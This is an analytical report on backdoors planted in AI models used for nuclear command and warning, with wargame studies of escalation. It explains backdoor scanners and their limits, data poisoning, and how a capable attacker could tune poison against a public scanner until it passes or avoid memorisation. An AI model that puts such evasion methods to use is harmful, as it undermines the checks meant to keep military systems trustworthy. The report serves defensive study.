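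The method works best when the trigger always leads to the same response. Microsoft says that triggers with more varied effects, such as insecure code written in many different ways, are harder to reconstruct. It has not tested the scanner on models that handle images or other kinds of data, so its tests do not cover a warning model that processes radar and infrared readings. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

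An outside check also raised doubts about the scanner's premise. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorised examples in a compromised model they had trained themselves, and only 1 of 512 generated texts related to the hidden behaviour. They found that their own method could amplify this weak signal, so the two techniques may work better together. But a scanner that depends on memorisation will miss a backdoor if the model does not memorise the attacker's examples.

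Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant triggers that no practical test will detect.

### Screening the training data

Another approach is to check the training data for poisoned examples before training the model. TrojAI mostly left this out because many organisations buy finished models and never see the training data. A state that builds its own model, or trains a purchased one further on classified examples, can inspect at least the data it adds.

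In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, black-box audits rarely caught narrow secret loyalties. A model that screened the training data did better, though its precision fell as the researchers made poisoned examples a smaller share of the data. Screening's advantage makes sense for the kind of attack they tested, because an example that openly teaches a model to help a rival is suspicious to anyone who reads it.

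Some poisoned training data looks harmless. Banerjee and Aarne describe research in which such data passed on a hidden trait and evaded even defenders who knew the attack's goal, and they say they know of no technique that detects it. Stricter filters can catch more of the poison, but they also tend to remove good data. A filter that wrongly rejected 1% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens would discard a trillion clean tokens.

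Banerjee and Aarne think it may be easier to search for examples that teach a few especially dangerous behaviours. In a nuclear force, these might include ignoring a missile track or misrouting an order. The classified training set for such a task would probably be small enough for people to check much of it by hand, but they could not check the civilian data used to train the base model as thoroughly.

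### What a scan result is worth

Even with a good scanner, a state still has to make a judgement. Suppose it believes there is an illustrative 2% chance that a rival has planted a trigger in a particular model. Suppose also that the scanner catches 90% of triggers and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models.

Out of 1,000 models like this one, 20 would be compromised and 980 clean. The scanner would catch 18 of the compromised models and raise false alarms on 49 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model was compromised would therefore be 18 in 67, or about 27%. Of the 933 models that passed, 2 would be compromised, so a clean result would lower the owner's estimate of the chance of compromise from 2% to about 0.2%.

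A capable state might evade the scanner much more often than the attackers in the tests did. If the detection method is public, the state can run it on its own poisoned copy and keep adjusting the poison until the copy passes. Suppose the scanner catches only 10% of such a state's triggers. It would catch 2 of the 20 compromised models and pass the other 18, along with 931 clean ones. A model that passed would still have an 18 in 949 chance, or 1.9%, of being compromised, which is almost the same as the owner's estimate before the scan.

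The starting estimate also matters. In a crisis, it might rise from 2% to 20% if intelligence indicated that a rival had been trying to reach the developer.

| Initial estimate | Share of triggers caught | Chance of compromise after an alarm | Chance of compromise after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 10% | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 90% | 82% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 10% | 33% | 19% |

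All four rows assume a false-alarm rate of 5%. The owner can estimate that rate by running the scanner on models it has good reason to consider clean. It can't estimate the catch rate this way, because it has no sample of the rival's triggers. Its confidence in a clean result therefore depends mostly on how skilled it thinks the rival is.

High scores in detection contests can also mislead. About half of the TrojAI models contained triggers. If a scanner caught 90% of triggers and had a 5% false-alarm rate, about 95% of its alarms would be correct with that mixture. If 2% of models were compromised, only 27% of its alarms would be correct.

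Running several scanners helps if they miss different triggers. Two independent scanners that each caught 90% of triggers would together miss only 1%. But if both relied on the model having memorised its poisoned examples, an attacker who avoided memorisation might evade both. An owner can make evasion harder by keeping some of its tests secret, as NIST did with its models, so that an attacker can't practise against them.

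If a scanner raises an alarm, the owner could discard the model, though it is probably clean and may be hard to replace. The owner could instead try to remove the suspected trigger, but Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. Attempting removal usually reduces the model's ordinary accuracy, so a false alarm would lead the owner to make a sound model worse. Even if the trigger was real, some of the hidden behaviour may remain, and the owner would need to use the same scanners to certify the repaired model.

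### Certifying how the model was made

If inspectors can't establish that a finished model has no planted trigger, they can try to certify the process that produced it. The company records where each piece of data came from, who changed it and which version of the model each training step produced. These provenance records give inspectors something to check besides the model's behaviour.

The records are useful only if an insider can't secretly rewrite them. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. Altering an old entry changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An insider could recalculate all the later fingerprints to hide the change, but an outside body that holds a copy of the latest fingerprint would be able to detect this. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend storing training data on write-once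 devices.

Banerjee and Aarne discuss keeping a full record of training by saving the parameters, data batch, random seeds and other settings at every step, but they expect storage to become a major bottleneck. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes. Saving it after each of 100,000 steps would fill 200,000 terabytes, even without the other records.

With a good log, inspectors can verify that nobody changed an entry after writing it, but not that the entry was true or that the data it lists were harmless. Reproducible training would let an independent team check whether the entries were true. The team would repeat the training with the recorded data, code and random seeds, and check that the resulting model had the same fingerprint as the original. A match would show that the recorded inputs produced the model and that nobody had secretly added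 anything.

Developers can't yet easily repeat a training run and get exactly the same result. Thousands of chips may add the same numbers in slightly different orders, and the small rounding differences grow over a long run. Banerjee and Aarne call for research on training methods that give exactly the same result each time. Without them, auditors who repeat a run and get a different result may struggle to tell whether someone tampered with the original.

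Repeating a whole training run would also cost about as much as the first one. Auditors could save money by replaying randomly chosen stretches between saved versions of the model. But if an insider had interfered with one stretch out of 1,000 and the auditors replayed 50, they would have a 5% chance of choosing the altered one.

Even a perfect match would not prove that the model was clean. If the declared data contained poison that nobody had noticed, the second run would reproduce the trigger.

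Two-person rules have a similar gap. American nuclear forces do not allow anyone to be alone with a weapon, and each member of a pair must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other. A developer can require two people to approve a change to a training set, so a rival must recruit or deceive both. But the second person may have a million new examples to review and, unlike someone watching a colleague open a weapon's casing, may have no way to recognise a wrong act.

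These measures take time and money, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that companies will adopt them for commercial reasons alone. The measures also have to be in place before training starts. If a military adapts an existing civilian model whose developer kept poor records, the certificate can cover only the later part of the model's history.

### Thompson's compiler and the reply to it

Computer scientists have worried for decades that a product may be unsafe even when its ingredients look clean. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run.

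Thompson imagined a compiler that recognised the login program and secretly added a master password to it. An inspector would find this by reading the compiler's source code, so Thompson had the compiler also recognise when it was compiling a new version of itself and insert both tricks into that version. The attacker could then delete every trace from the source code, leaving nothing for an inspector to find there, and each new compiler would still inherit the flaw from the one that built it. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

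David A. Wheeler developed a reply called diverse double-compiling, first in a 2005 paper and then in a 2009 dissertation. The inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from a different origin. This produces a new compiler whose machine instructions will differ from the suspect's, but it should behave the same way if neither of the original compilers has been tampered with. The inspector then uses the new compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler hasn't been tampered with, this second result should match it bit for bit.

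The second compiler can have other flaws as long as it is free of the same trick, so an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. Compilation must also be repeatable, since otherwise an innocent difference would look like tampering. British inspectors of Huawei's telecom equipment had this problem when they tried to match source code to finished products. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, but people must still read the source to decide whether it is safe.

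AI developers face a version of Thompson's problem because they use existing models to help build new ones. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successors through the training data it generates. A compromised model used to filter training data could also let poisoned examples through. Each new model might then inherit a flaw that its builders could not find in their own code.

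Part of Wheeler's solution also applies to AI models. One method of passing hidden traits from an old model to a new one through harmless-looking data works only if both come from the same base model. A developer can block this by generating the training data with an unrelated model. It can also filter the data with a model unrelated to the one that generated it, so that an attacker has to corrupt both.

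The final comparison does not work for AI models. Two honest compilers can lead to identical machine code, but two training runs with different base models or different data produce different parameters, even if neither contains a trigger. AI models also have no equivalent of readable source code, since nobody can read trillions of words of training data and work out exactly how the resulting model should behave.

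### What a certificate could cover

For a large model, a state could certify that the installed copy is the one its officials approved, and that the records of the model's later training are complete and unaltered. If training becomes reproducible, the state could also certify that those records describe the ingredients that produced the model. It could state, to a chosen level of confidence, how often the model fails under ordinary conditions, and list the scans the model has passed. These checks would make some attacks harder, especially late substitutions by an insider.

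No current method would let a state certify that its military AI contains no planted trigger. An accurate certificate would have to list the kinds of trigger the inspectors looked for, the level of attacker skill they assumed, and the parts of the model's history they could not verify. It would also have to expire whenever the model was updated.

Very small models are an exception, because inspectors may be able to test every possible input. Suppose a model receives four sensor readings, each with 256 possible values. A computer running a million tests a second could try all of the roughly 4.3 billion combinations in about 72 minutes. If the model keeps no memory of earlier inputs, these tests would include any input that activates a trigger. The inspectors would still need an independent way to know the right answer for each combination, or at least to recognise a dangerous answer.

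With twelve readings instead of four, the number of combinations rises to about 8 × 10^28, and the same computer could not test them all in the lifetime of the universe. A model that reads satellite images or written reports has far more possible inputs than that.

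## What does the hacking threat to nuclear command systems show?

Nuclear-armed states have worried about hackers in their command systems for more than forty years. Their experience is the closest precedent for a deterrent whose owner can't be sure of its software. There is no publicly confirmed case of a hacker disabling a nuclear force, so the evidence comes mostly from official reviews, faults that might have been attacks, and scholars' reasoning about what leaders would do.

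### The film that worried Reagan

In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into a NORAD computer, mistakes it for a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. On 8 June 1983 President Ronald Reagan described the plot to a room of officials and members of Congress, according to MEL Magazine's account of Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*. Reagan asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could happen. A week later Vessey told him "the problem is much worse than you think," according to Kaplan's account, quoted in *WarGames and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Jerz's Literacy Weblog, 2016).

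The review led to the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), a presidential directive that made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for assessing how vulnerable government computers and communications were. The released text never mentions nuclear forces, although censors removed part of it.

Military officials told Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher who campaigned against nuclear weapons, that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon had found a way for outsiders to take control of a naval radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines. Blair described this in a 2017 article that Gulf News reprinted as *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*. The Navy could not be certain that the transmitter was secure, so it began requiring crews to confirm any unexpected launch order through a second source.

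### Losing contact with 50 missiles

On 23 October 2010, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact for about 45 minutes with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of America's land-based intercontinental missiles. Five underground control centres took turns asking each missile for its status. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the queries fell out of sync and jammed the link. Cronk (2010), in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*, quotes an Air Force spokesman saying that one centre "didn't wait to take its turn."

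The crews isolated the problem and restored contact, and investigators blamed a circuit card. Pessin (2010) reported in *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* that the same type of part had failed at two other control centres in the late 1990s. John Noonan, a former missile officer, told a panel that in 300 day-long shifts he had lost contact with a single missile perhaps three or four times. In this incident, crews lost contact with 50 at once. Any centre can take over the whole squadron's missiles if another fails, and this arrangement seems also to have let one faulty centre disrupt all of them.

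At first nobody could be sure that the outage was only a fault. Security teams spent several hours inspecting every silo for intruders. Officials grew much less worried once they knew that the cause was technical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010). The military's early reason for ruling out an attack was weak. It did not yet know the cause, but it did not suspect malicious actors because it considered the systems almost impossible to hack, according to an early report in The Atlantic quoted in emptywheel's *We've Never Lost Complete Command and Control and Functionality of 50 ICBMs* (2010).

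President Barack Obama ordered a wider search for weaknesses, code-named Red Domino. Its conclusions remain classified, according to Borja (2020) in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force*. Officials involved told Blair that internet connections at the Minuteman silos could have allowed hackers to shut down the missiles' guidance systems, which would have taken days or weeks to repair. If the officials were right, the military was correct that nobody had attacked in 2010 but had the wrong reason for being confident.

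Accounts also differ on whether the missiles could be launched during the outage. Blair writes that the crews could not have fired them. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the Air Force said it never lost the ability to launch. Both may be true, because an airborne command post could have taken over from the underground crews.

### Why modernisation can add risk

Much of the American nuclear command system predates the web. Lin (2021), in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, reports that many senior military leaders considered the cyber threat to it fairly minimal. He attributes this more to the system's wiring than to its age. Engineers had added new parts over the years, but they connected them to an old network of direct, hardwired links with few outside connections.

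The plans that Lin examined would replace those links with a network that uses internet protocols and connects more closely to conventional forces. More connections give an intruder more ways in. He thinks complexity will create at least as much risk. Commanders who want one system for both nuclear and conventional operations need it to do more, which requires more code and more interactions between programs. Each addition can introduce a flaw and makes the whole system harder for inspectors to evaluate.

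New systems also lack a record of use. Engineers corrected faults in the old system over decades, and Lin observes that a new one would need decades of use to gain similar operating experience. He does not expect the people in charge to favour security on their own, because users rarely give up a feature to make a system safer, and the armed services that control the budgets care mostly about conventional fighting.

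Lin wrote when few details of the new command network were public, so his argument rests on general experience with software. The best evidence that this experience applies to weapons is a 2018 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Testers using fairly simple tools took control of weapon systems under development and operated largely undetected. Borja adds that the office confirmed that the study included nuclear systems.

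Keeping the old network is also risky. General John Hyten, who then led Strategic Command, said in 2019 that the system was reliable but doubted it would still do its job in about a decade. Lin is open to replacing it, and proposes building a simple core for the essential nuclear functions first and running old and new components side by side for a long period to compare their outputs.

### Lindsay's three risks

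If an intruder reaches a nuclear command system, the consequences depend on how people respond. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, describes 21 ways hacking could lead to nuclear escalation and warns of three broad risks: organisational breakdown, confused decisions and rational miscalculation.

In an organisational breakdown, the system does something that no national leader chose. A fault in the intruder's code might trigger a launch, or a corrupted guidance system might send a warhead to the wrong city. An insider or a hacker with false credentials might send an order that the leadership never gave.

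Confused leaders still make decisions, but they make them with bad information or in a panic. If screens begin to fail during a crisis and reports from distant units stop making sense, leaders may realise that an enemy is inside the network without knowing how much it controls. Lindsay points out that this alone does not explain why they would attack, since a leader who learns that his forces are weaker than he thought also has a reason to settle. Nuclear command systems have produced hundreds and perhaps thousands of false alarms without a launch, although Lindsay leaves open whether this reflects good organisation or luck.

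Rational miscalculation can occur when an attacker has secretly disabled an enemy's command system. The attacker can't use this as a threat, because the enemy would repair the damage if it found out. Both sides may then stand firm, as they might if one of them trusted a compromised AI system. Lindsay, who developed this argument with Erik Gartzke, considers rational miscalculation the most dangerous of the 21 cases because clear-headed leaders could end up at war.

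Lindsay rates only four of the 21 pathways as plausible without many supporting assumptions, and he stresses that all of them are very unlikely. He still takes them seriously because even a slight increase in the chance of nuclear war matters.

### Attacks on shared systems

Many systems that serve nuclear forces also serve conventional ones. The same satellite can detect both intercontinental missiles and the shorter-range missiles that armies fire in a conventional war. Analysts call this overlap entanglement. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, argued in 2018 that entanglement could turn a conventional war nuclear even if neither side had planned to use nuclear weapons.

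Suppose the United States and China are fighting a conventional war, and China hacks an American satellite network to protect its short-range missiles from interception. The hack also deprives the Americans of part of their warning of a nuclear attack. They can see that they have lost it, but they can't tell why China hacked the network, because China would also have reason to blind the same satellites before a nuclear strike.

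Lindsay describes three fears that could follow. American leaders might think that a nuclear attack was coming, or that they would soon be unable to command their own weapons. They might also think they were losing their chance to limit the damage with a counterforce strike, an attack on the enemy's weapons and command systems. Any of these fears could make waiting seem more dangerous than acting.

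Acton's argument also applies to American attacks on Chinese or Russian dual-use systems, which could cause the same alarm in Beijing or Moscow. He thought scholars had paid too little attention to attacks on American systems. Hacking makes an intruder's motive still harder to read, because spies and saboteurs break into networks in the same way. Lin explains that a state that finds an intruder in its nuclear command system can't know whether the intruder came to spy or to do damage until the hostile code runs.

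No war has tested the argument. Studies of real cases, wargames and surveys have generally found that cyber operations do not make crises more violent, which is some reassurance. But most hacking does not threaten a state's ability to retaliate, so those results may not hold for an attack on nuclear command.

### Schneider's network argument

Scholars who study cyber operations disagree about whether they make nuclear war more likely. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the answer depends on the structure of the network under attack. A network is a set of nodes, such as sensors and command posts, and the links between them. A network with many small nodes and many routes can lose a large number of nodes and still work, as the internet does. If a few large hubs carry most of the traffic, losing one or two may bring down the rest. States still build hubs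 because they are efficient and easier to control.

She combines this difference with entanglement to predict which kind of nuclear escalation each design makes most likely.

| | A few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared with conventional forces** | Inadvertent escalation | Accidental use |
| **Separate from conventional forces** | Deliberate escalation | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

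Escalation is deliberate when a state chooses nuclear use as part of its strategy. This is more likely when a command system relies on a few separate hubs, because an attacker can be fairly sure what it is hitting and how much damage will follow. An attacker that believes it can blind its enemy or cut off the enemy's leaders may decide to strike first. Command posts are especially tempting targets because governments keep them few, so that no rogue officer can order a launch, and the loss of one could cripple the force.

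Acton argues that inadvertent escalation can begin in a conventional war. A large data centre that processes intelligence for every kind of operation is a natural target in such a war, and destroying it would also weaken its owner's ability to detect a nuclear attack. Spreading the work across many small sites makes each one a less valuable target.

Nuclear use is accidental when nobody decided on it. A dense, shared network makes accidental use more likely because neither its owner nor an attacker fully understands how a failure will spread. Fear of hacking can add to the danger, because a state that expects to lose contact with its forces may put them on alert or predelegate, giving lower commanders advance authority to use their weapons. Schneider warns that even a minor malfunction could then have terrible results.

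She thinks attacks that damage trust in data are the most dangerous. Modern intelligence centres use algorithms to combine information from many sensors. An intruder who alters data at the centre can do more than one who corrupts a single sensor, which may achieve little because the other sensors will contradict it. Operators often don't understand how the algorithm reaches its results, so if they discover a small manipulation they may stop believing anything the system shows them, and the attacker will have made the network useless without destroying it.

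This part of the argument applies most directly to planted triggers. If analysts learned that a rival had altered one of a warning model's judgements, they would have no obvious way to tell which of the others were sound.

Schneider derives her predictions from network theory and has not tested them against a set of cases. Two of her points are also in tension. She writes that manipulated information could make the chance of accidental nuclear use extraordinarily high, but also that people have so far been overly cautious about nuclear false alarms. If that caution persists, operators who distrust a warning system may ignore it. This would make an accidental war less likely, but it could delay retaliation against a real attack, which would violate the "always" half of the always/never rule.

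Schneider's table also complicates the usual remedy for entanglement. Lin wants designers to limit the conventional tasks that nuclear systems perform. But in Schneider's account, a state that separates its nuclear network and keeps only a few hubs gives an attacker a clearer target, so it would also have to pay for more nodes and routes.

### How hard is it to get in?

All of these dangers assume an attacker who can reach the system, and both scholars consider gaining that access very difficult. Lindsay writes that attackers mounting a covert operation against nuclear command would have to gather detailed intelligence, master the enemy's particular equipment, rehearse the attack and predict how people on the other side would work around the failure. They would also want to stay connected to their code throughout the operation so that they could monitor and update it.

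He compares this with Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment, which took years to prepare even though its target was much easier than a working nuclear force. He expects only nuclear-armed states to attempt an attack on nuclear command, since an attacker would want forces of its own in case the attack failed. Schneider adds that reaching a command post might require tapping cables inside the enemy's territory or intercepting encrypted signals at close range. Corrupting the weapons themselves through their components would take years of work in the supply chain. She still considers this the most dangerous attack on weapons, because an attacker that had compromised many of them might risk a first strike.

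States have tried, or at least planned, to interfere with nuclear command systems. During the Cold War, an American programme called Canopy Wing combined electronic warfare and information operations to disrupt Soviet military control. Warsaw Pact officials discovered the programme through espionage, and what they learned of the plan frightened them. One account that Lindsay quotes says it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines." Technical difficulty makes a successful attack less likely, but a state may still suspect one.

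### What carries over to AI

A planted trigger, like a network intrusion, must stay secret. If a rival reveals a trigger, the owner can replace the model, just as they could close an intrusion that a hacker revealed. The effects of both are also uncertain. Lindsay notes that networks change during a war as parts fail and commanders switch to backup methods, so an intrusion that works on the first day may be useless soon after. Retraining a model can likewise make a trigger useless.

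A flaw in a shared component can also affect many systems at once. One type of circuit card failed at three missile control centres over more than a decade. Schneider worries about chips and navigation systems that many weapons share. A base model used in several military tools would create the same kind of dependence.

The comparison with hacking is weaker when investigators have to explain a failure. In 2010, engineers could isolate one control centre, trace the fault to a card and replace it. They knew how the equipment was supposed to work, and finding the cause settled whether anyone had attacked. If an AI model misread a missile track, there would be no faulty card to find. Nobody can read a model's learned behaviour line by line, so investigators might repair or discard it without ever learning whether a rival had interfered.

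Routine testing would also help less against a hidden backdoor. Borja describes simulated launches in which American crews test a missile's electronics up to the point of ignition, and Lin proposes running old and new systems side by side. Both methods can expose ordinary faults, but they would miss a backdoor if its trigger did not come up during the test.

A military can also use a general-purpose model in more systems than a traditional component. An attacker that wants to hack several kinds of aircraft and missile usually needs a separate way into each, which Schneider counts as an important protection. If intelligence, logistics and nuclear planning all used one model, that protection would disappear, and nuclear and conventional forces would be deeply entangled. A rival might plant a backdoor to disrupt conventional supply lines, but an owner that found it in a nuclear planning tool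 could reasonably conclude that the rival was preparing to disarm it.

The difficulty of covert access applies only partly to backdoors in military AI. Most of the obstacles Lindsay describes come from having to break into a guarded network and stay there. A rival that plants a trigger at the AI's developer avoids many of them, but loses the connection that would let a hacker check on the attack and correct it.

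## Does doubt about its own forces push a state to strike early?

Suppose a government learns in a crisis that a rival may have planted a backdoor in the AI its nuclear forces depend on. The forces seem to work today, but they might fail after an enemy attack. Many strategists would worry that the government might use its forces while it still could.

The economist Thomas Schelling described part of this danger in the late 1950s as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Each also knows the other is thinking the same way, which gives him another reason to shoot. Two nuclear powers could be in a similar position if each would suffer much less by striking first than by striking second.

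A state that might lose its forces has a further reason to strike early. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, quote a 1987 warning from Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, that the superpowers could become so worried about the vulnerability of their command systems that they would seriously consider striking first. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* suggests that little added pressure would lead North Korea to do so. Its forces are small, and in its 2022 nuclear law it threatens to strike preemptively if it judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming.

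### Would a suspect force be any use for a first strike?

The main objection is that a state that distrusts its forces must also distrust them for a first strike, which would depend on the same missiles, targeting software and communications. If a hidden backdoor disabled them, the state would have started a nuclear war without reducing its rival's ability to fight.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a state suffers 100 units of harm if it is struck and none if peace holds. Striking first brings it 60 units of harm if its forces work, because the rival has fewer weapons left to fire back, and 100 if they fail. Let *p* be the chance that the rival attacks if the state waits, and *s* the chance that the trigger makes the state's first strike fail.

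Waiting leads to an average loss of 100*p*. Striking leads to an average loss of 60(1 − *s*) + 100*s*, which simplifies to 60 + 40*s*. Striking therefore looks better only when *p* exceeds 0.6 + 0.4*s*.

A state that fully trusts its forces (*s* = 0) would have to think an enemy attack at least 60% likely before it expected to lose less by striking first. If it sees an even chance that the trigger would spoil its strike, the threshold rises to 80%. If it is certain that the strike would fail, it never expects to lose less by striking. In this example, doubt about the forces makes a first strike less attractive.

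The threshold also depends on how much harm a successful first strike would prevent. If the rival's submarines would survive, the loss after a successful strike might still be 90, and the threshold would start at 90% even for a state with no doubts about its own forces. Leaders would also have to estimate *p* during a crisis, and the calculation leaves out any moral objection to starting a nuclear war.

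### When the trigger blocks only retaliation

The objection fails if the trigger would stop retaliation but leave a first strike unaffected. This could happen because retaliation may rely on models that a first strike does not need. A state that strikes first chooses the time, and its planners can check the targets by hand and send orders over an undamaged network. To retaliate, it may need one model to recognise incoming missiles and another to route orders around destroyed command posts. A rival could plant a trigger that responds to the signature of its own missiles or to the loss of several command posts at once, conditions that would not occur before it attacked.

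Suppose the owner is 80% sure that its forces contain a trigger. It thinks the rival is 70% likely to attack if the rival planted one and 30% likely if not. The overall chance of attack is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. If the trigger would also spoil a first strike, *s* is 0.8 and the threshold is 92%, so waiting looks much better. If the trigger blocks only retaliation, *s* is 0 and the threshold is 60%, so striking now looks slightly better, even though the owner is still only 80% sure that the trigger exists.

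The owner may not know which kind of trigger it faces. It might find evidence that a rival had gained access to a developer's training data but not know what the rival had taught the model. Its estimate of *s* would then depend largely on which tasks it had given to AI. A force that used AI only for warning and for handling damaged communications would still look usable for a first strike, while one that also used it for targeting would look less usable.

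### When doubt grows with time

Doubt is also more dangerous if a state expects it to grow. The state may see an intruder spreading through its systems, or know that engineers will soon replace a model it trusts with one it does not.

Suppose there is a 65% chance that the rival will attack, but the owner expects news tomorrow, before any attack could come. Bad news would raise the chance to 90%, good news would lower it to 40%, and the two are equally likely.

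If the owner fully trusts its forces and expects to trust them tomorrow, it should wait for the news. After bad news it could strike and lose 60, and after good news it could hold back and lose 40 on average. The average loss from waiting is therefore 50, compared with 60 from striking today.

Now suppose that the forces work today but will certainly be useless for a first strike tomorrow. After bad news, the owner's best option would have an expected loss of 90. The expected loss from waiting is now 65, so striking today looks better.

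Constant doubt doesn't create this pressure to strike early. If a strike has a 50% chance of failing both today and tomorrow, striking means a loss of 80 on either day. Waiting for the news means an average loss of only 60, because the owner can still strike if the news is bad. The owner can also use the time to inspect the model or prepare a replacement.

If the rival that planted the trigger is sure it will stop most retaliation, the rival might expect a loss of 20 from striking first, which would lower its own threshold to 20%. If it thinks the trigger has a one-in-four chance of failing, and that failure would mean a loss of 100, the threshold rises to 40%. So the rival's confidence in its trigger could be more dangerous than the owner's doubt about its forces.

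### An experiment with 580 players

Schneider and her co-authors used a wargame about hacking to test the effects of doubt and confidence. They ran it with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including universities, military colleges and a national laboratory. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country called Our State, in a crisis with an equally strong neighbour, Other State.

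The game had two scenarios and took about three hours. In the first, Other State stirred up an uprising in a disputed region, sent in security forces and threatened to use any means, including nuclear weapons, to keep it. In the second, it invaded Our State, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them preemptively. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 kinds of action, and players explained their thinking in surveys.

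The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Teams in the first group learned that they had an exploit, a way to hack Other State's nuclear command system and cut off its ability to launch. Teams in the second learned that they had a vulnerability, meaning that Other State could do the same to them. The third group had both, and the fourth had neither. The researchers described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same words, saying that the attack was very likely to succeed but that nobody knew how long its effects would last.

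No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, about 9% did, and all of them had the exploit.

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
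| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

Fear of being hacked did not lead teams to strike early. No team cited its vulnerability in its plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more cautious with nuclear weapons. Some gave reasons consistent with the main objection. One player said the team had not used its weapons because it "thought NC3 might be compromised." Another doubted that the country's deterrent was real.

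Players' confidence in their own exploit was more dangerous than doubt about their own forces. They trusted the exploit more than the researchers' cautious description justified, and tended to play down the vulnerability. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans for the second scenario. In that scenario, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign to disable Other State's nuclear weapons. Of these, 39 included hacking its command system, and 19 combined the hacking with other attacks, such as air strikes.

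Vulnerability still led several teams to make risky choices, turning to predelegation or automatic retaliation. One told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to inform Other State of the order. If a real state gave that order, a commander might mistake an ordinary software failure for an enemy attack and launch.

Some teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability also used the exploit because they feared that Other State had already compromised them. One team planned to hack Other State's command system to "buy time in preventing nuclear attack." Doubt may therefore encourage a state to hack first even if it does not encourage a nuclear strike. In the first scenario, however, teams with both were about half as likely to use the exploit as teams with no vulnerability.

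These results support the objection, but they don't cover a trigger that blocks only retaliation. The researchers told vulnerable teams that a hack would stop them from launching, without distinguishing a first strike from retaliation. The groups were also fairly small. If the researchers divided the teams evenly, the 21% of exploit-only teams that used nuclear weapons amounted to about six teams. Nobody told the players that their doubt would grow, though a team could have feared losing its forces once Other State used its exploit.

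### Doubt about a rival's AI

A smaller study, *Algorithmic Stability*, looked at uncertainty about an opponent's AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two games in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players represented Green State, which was defending an ally against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. One group received an estimate of how far Purple State had built AI into its military and government. The other group knew that Purple State had such AI but not how the rival used it.

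Purple State's scripted moves escalated from threats to limited strikes and then to large conventional attacks, including attacks on Green State's early-warning radars. After each round of strikes, players rated the risk that their response would lead to nuclear escalation. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly in either round.

Their conventional responses did differ. In the last round, players who knew about the rival's AI preferred limited strikes that left a way out. Those who did not know chose stronger but still non-nuclear attacks, arguing that escalating quickly might end the crisis. Earlier in the game, these players had also chosen more mid-level responses, partly to test what the rival could do.

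CSIS interprets this as a possible new route to inadvertent escalation, in which a state attacks harder because it does not understand its opponent's AI. The evidence is thin. The games had only 29 players, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference in perceived nuclear risk. The study also reported at least six comparisons between the groups, and only one was significant. Even if AI knowledge had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result.

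None of these players had reason to doubt their own AI, so the study gives no direct evidence about planted triggers. But it suggests that if a state suspected one and disconnected its models or changed how it used them, a rival would know less about how the state's forces worked and might plan a heavier conventional attack.

### Would real leaders behave like the players?

Researchers can use games to study decisions with almost no real examples, and the group discussions in them resemble a cabinet meeting more than individual surveys do. Schneider and colleagues cite Schelling's observation that players could become so absorbed that a game seemed real, or at least possible.

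But the players' families are not at risk, and the game ends after three hours. Of the 580 players, about 16% said they had nuclear expertise, 15% described themselves as cyber experts, and 71% were American. They also faced no live opponent who could respond to their plans. It is hard to say how these differences from a real crisis affect the results. Real stakes might make leaders more cautious, but exhaustion and days of alarming intelligence could make them more rash.

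The comparison between groups is probably more reliable than the percentages. All the teams faced the same artificial crisis, so its artificiality alone does not explain why the teams with exploits behaved more aggressively, though it could have affected the size of the difference. The 21% figure is not an estimate of the chance that a real government with a planted trigger would use nuclear weapons.

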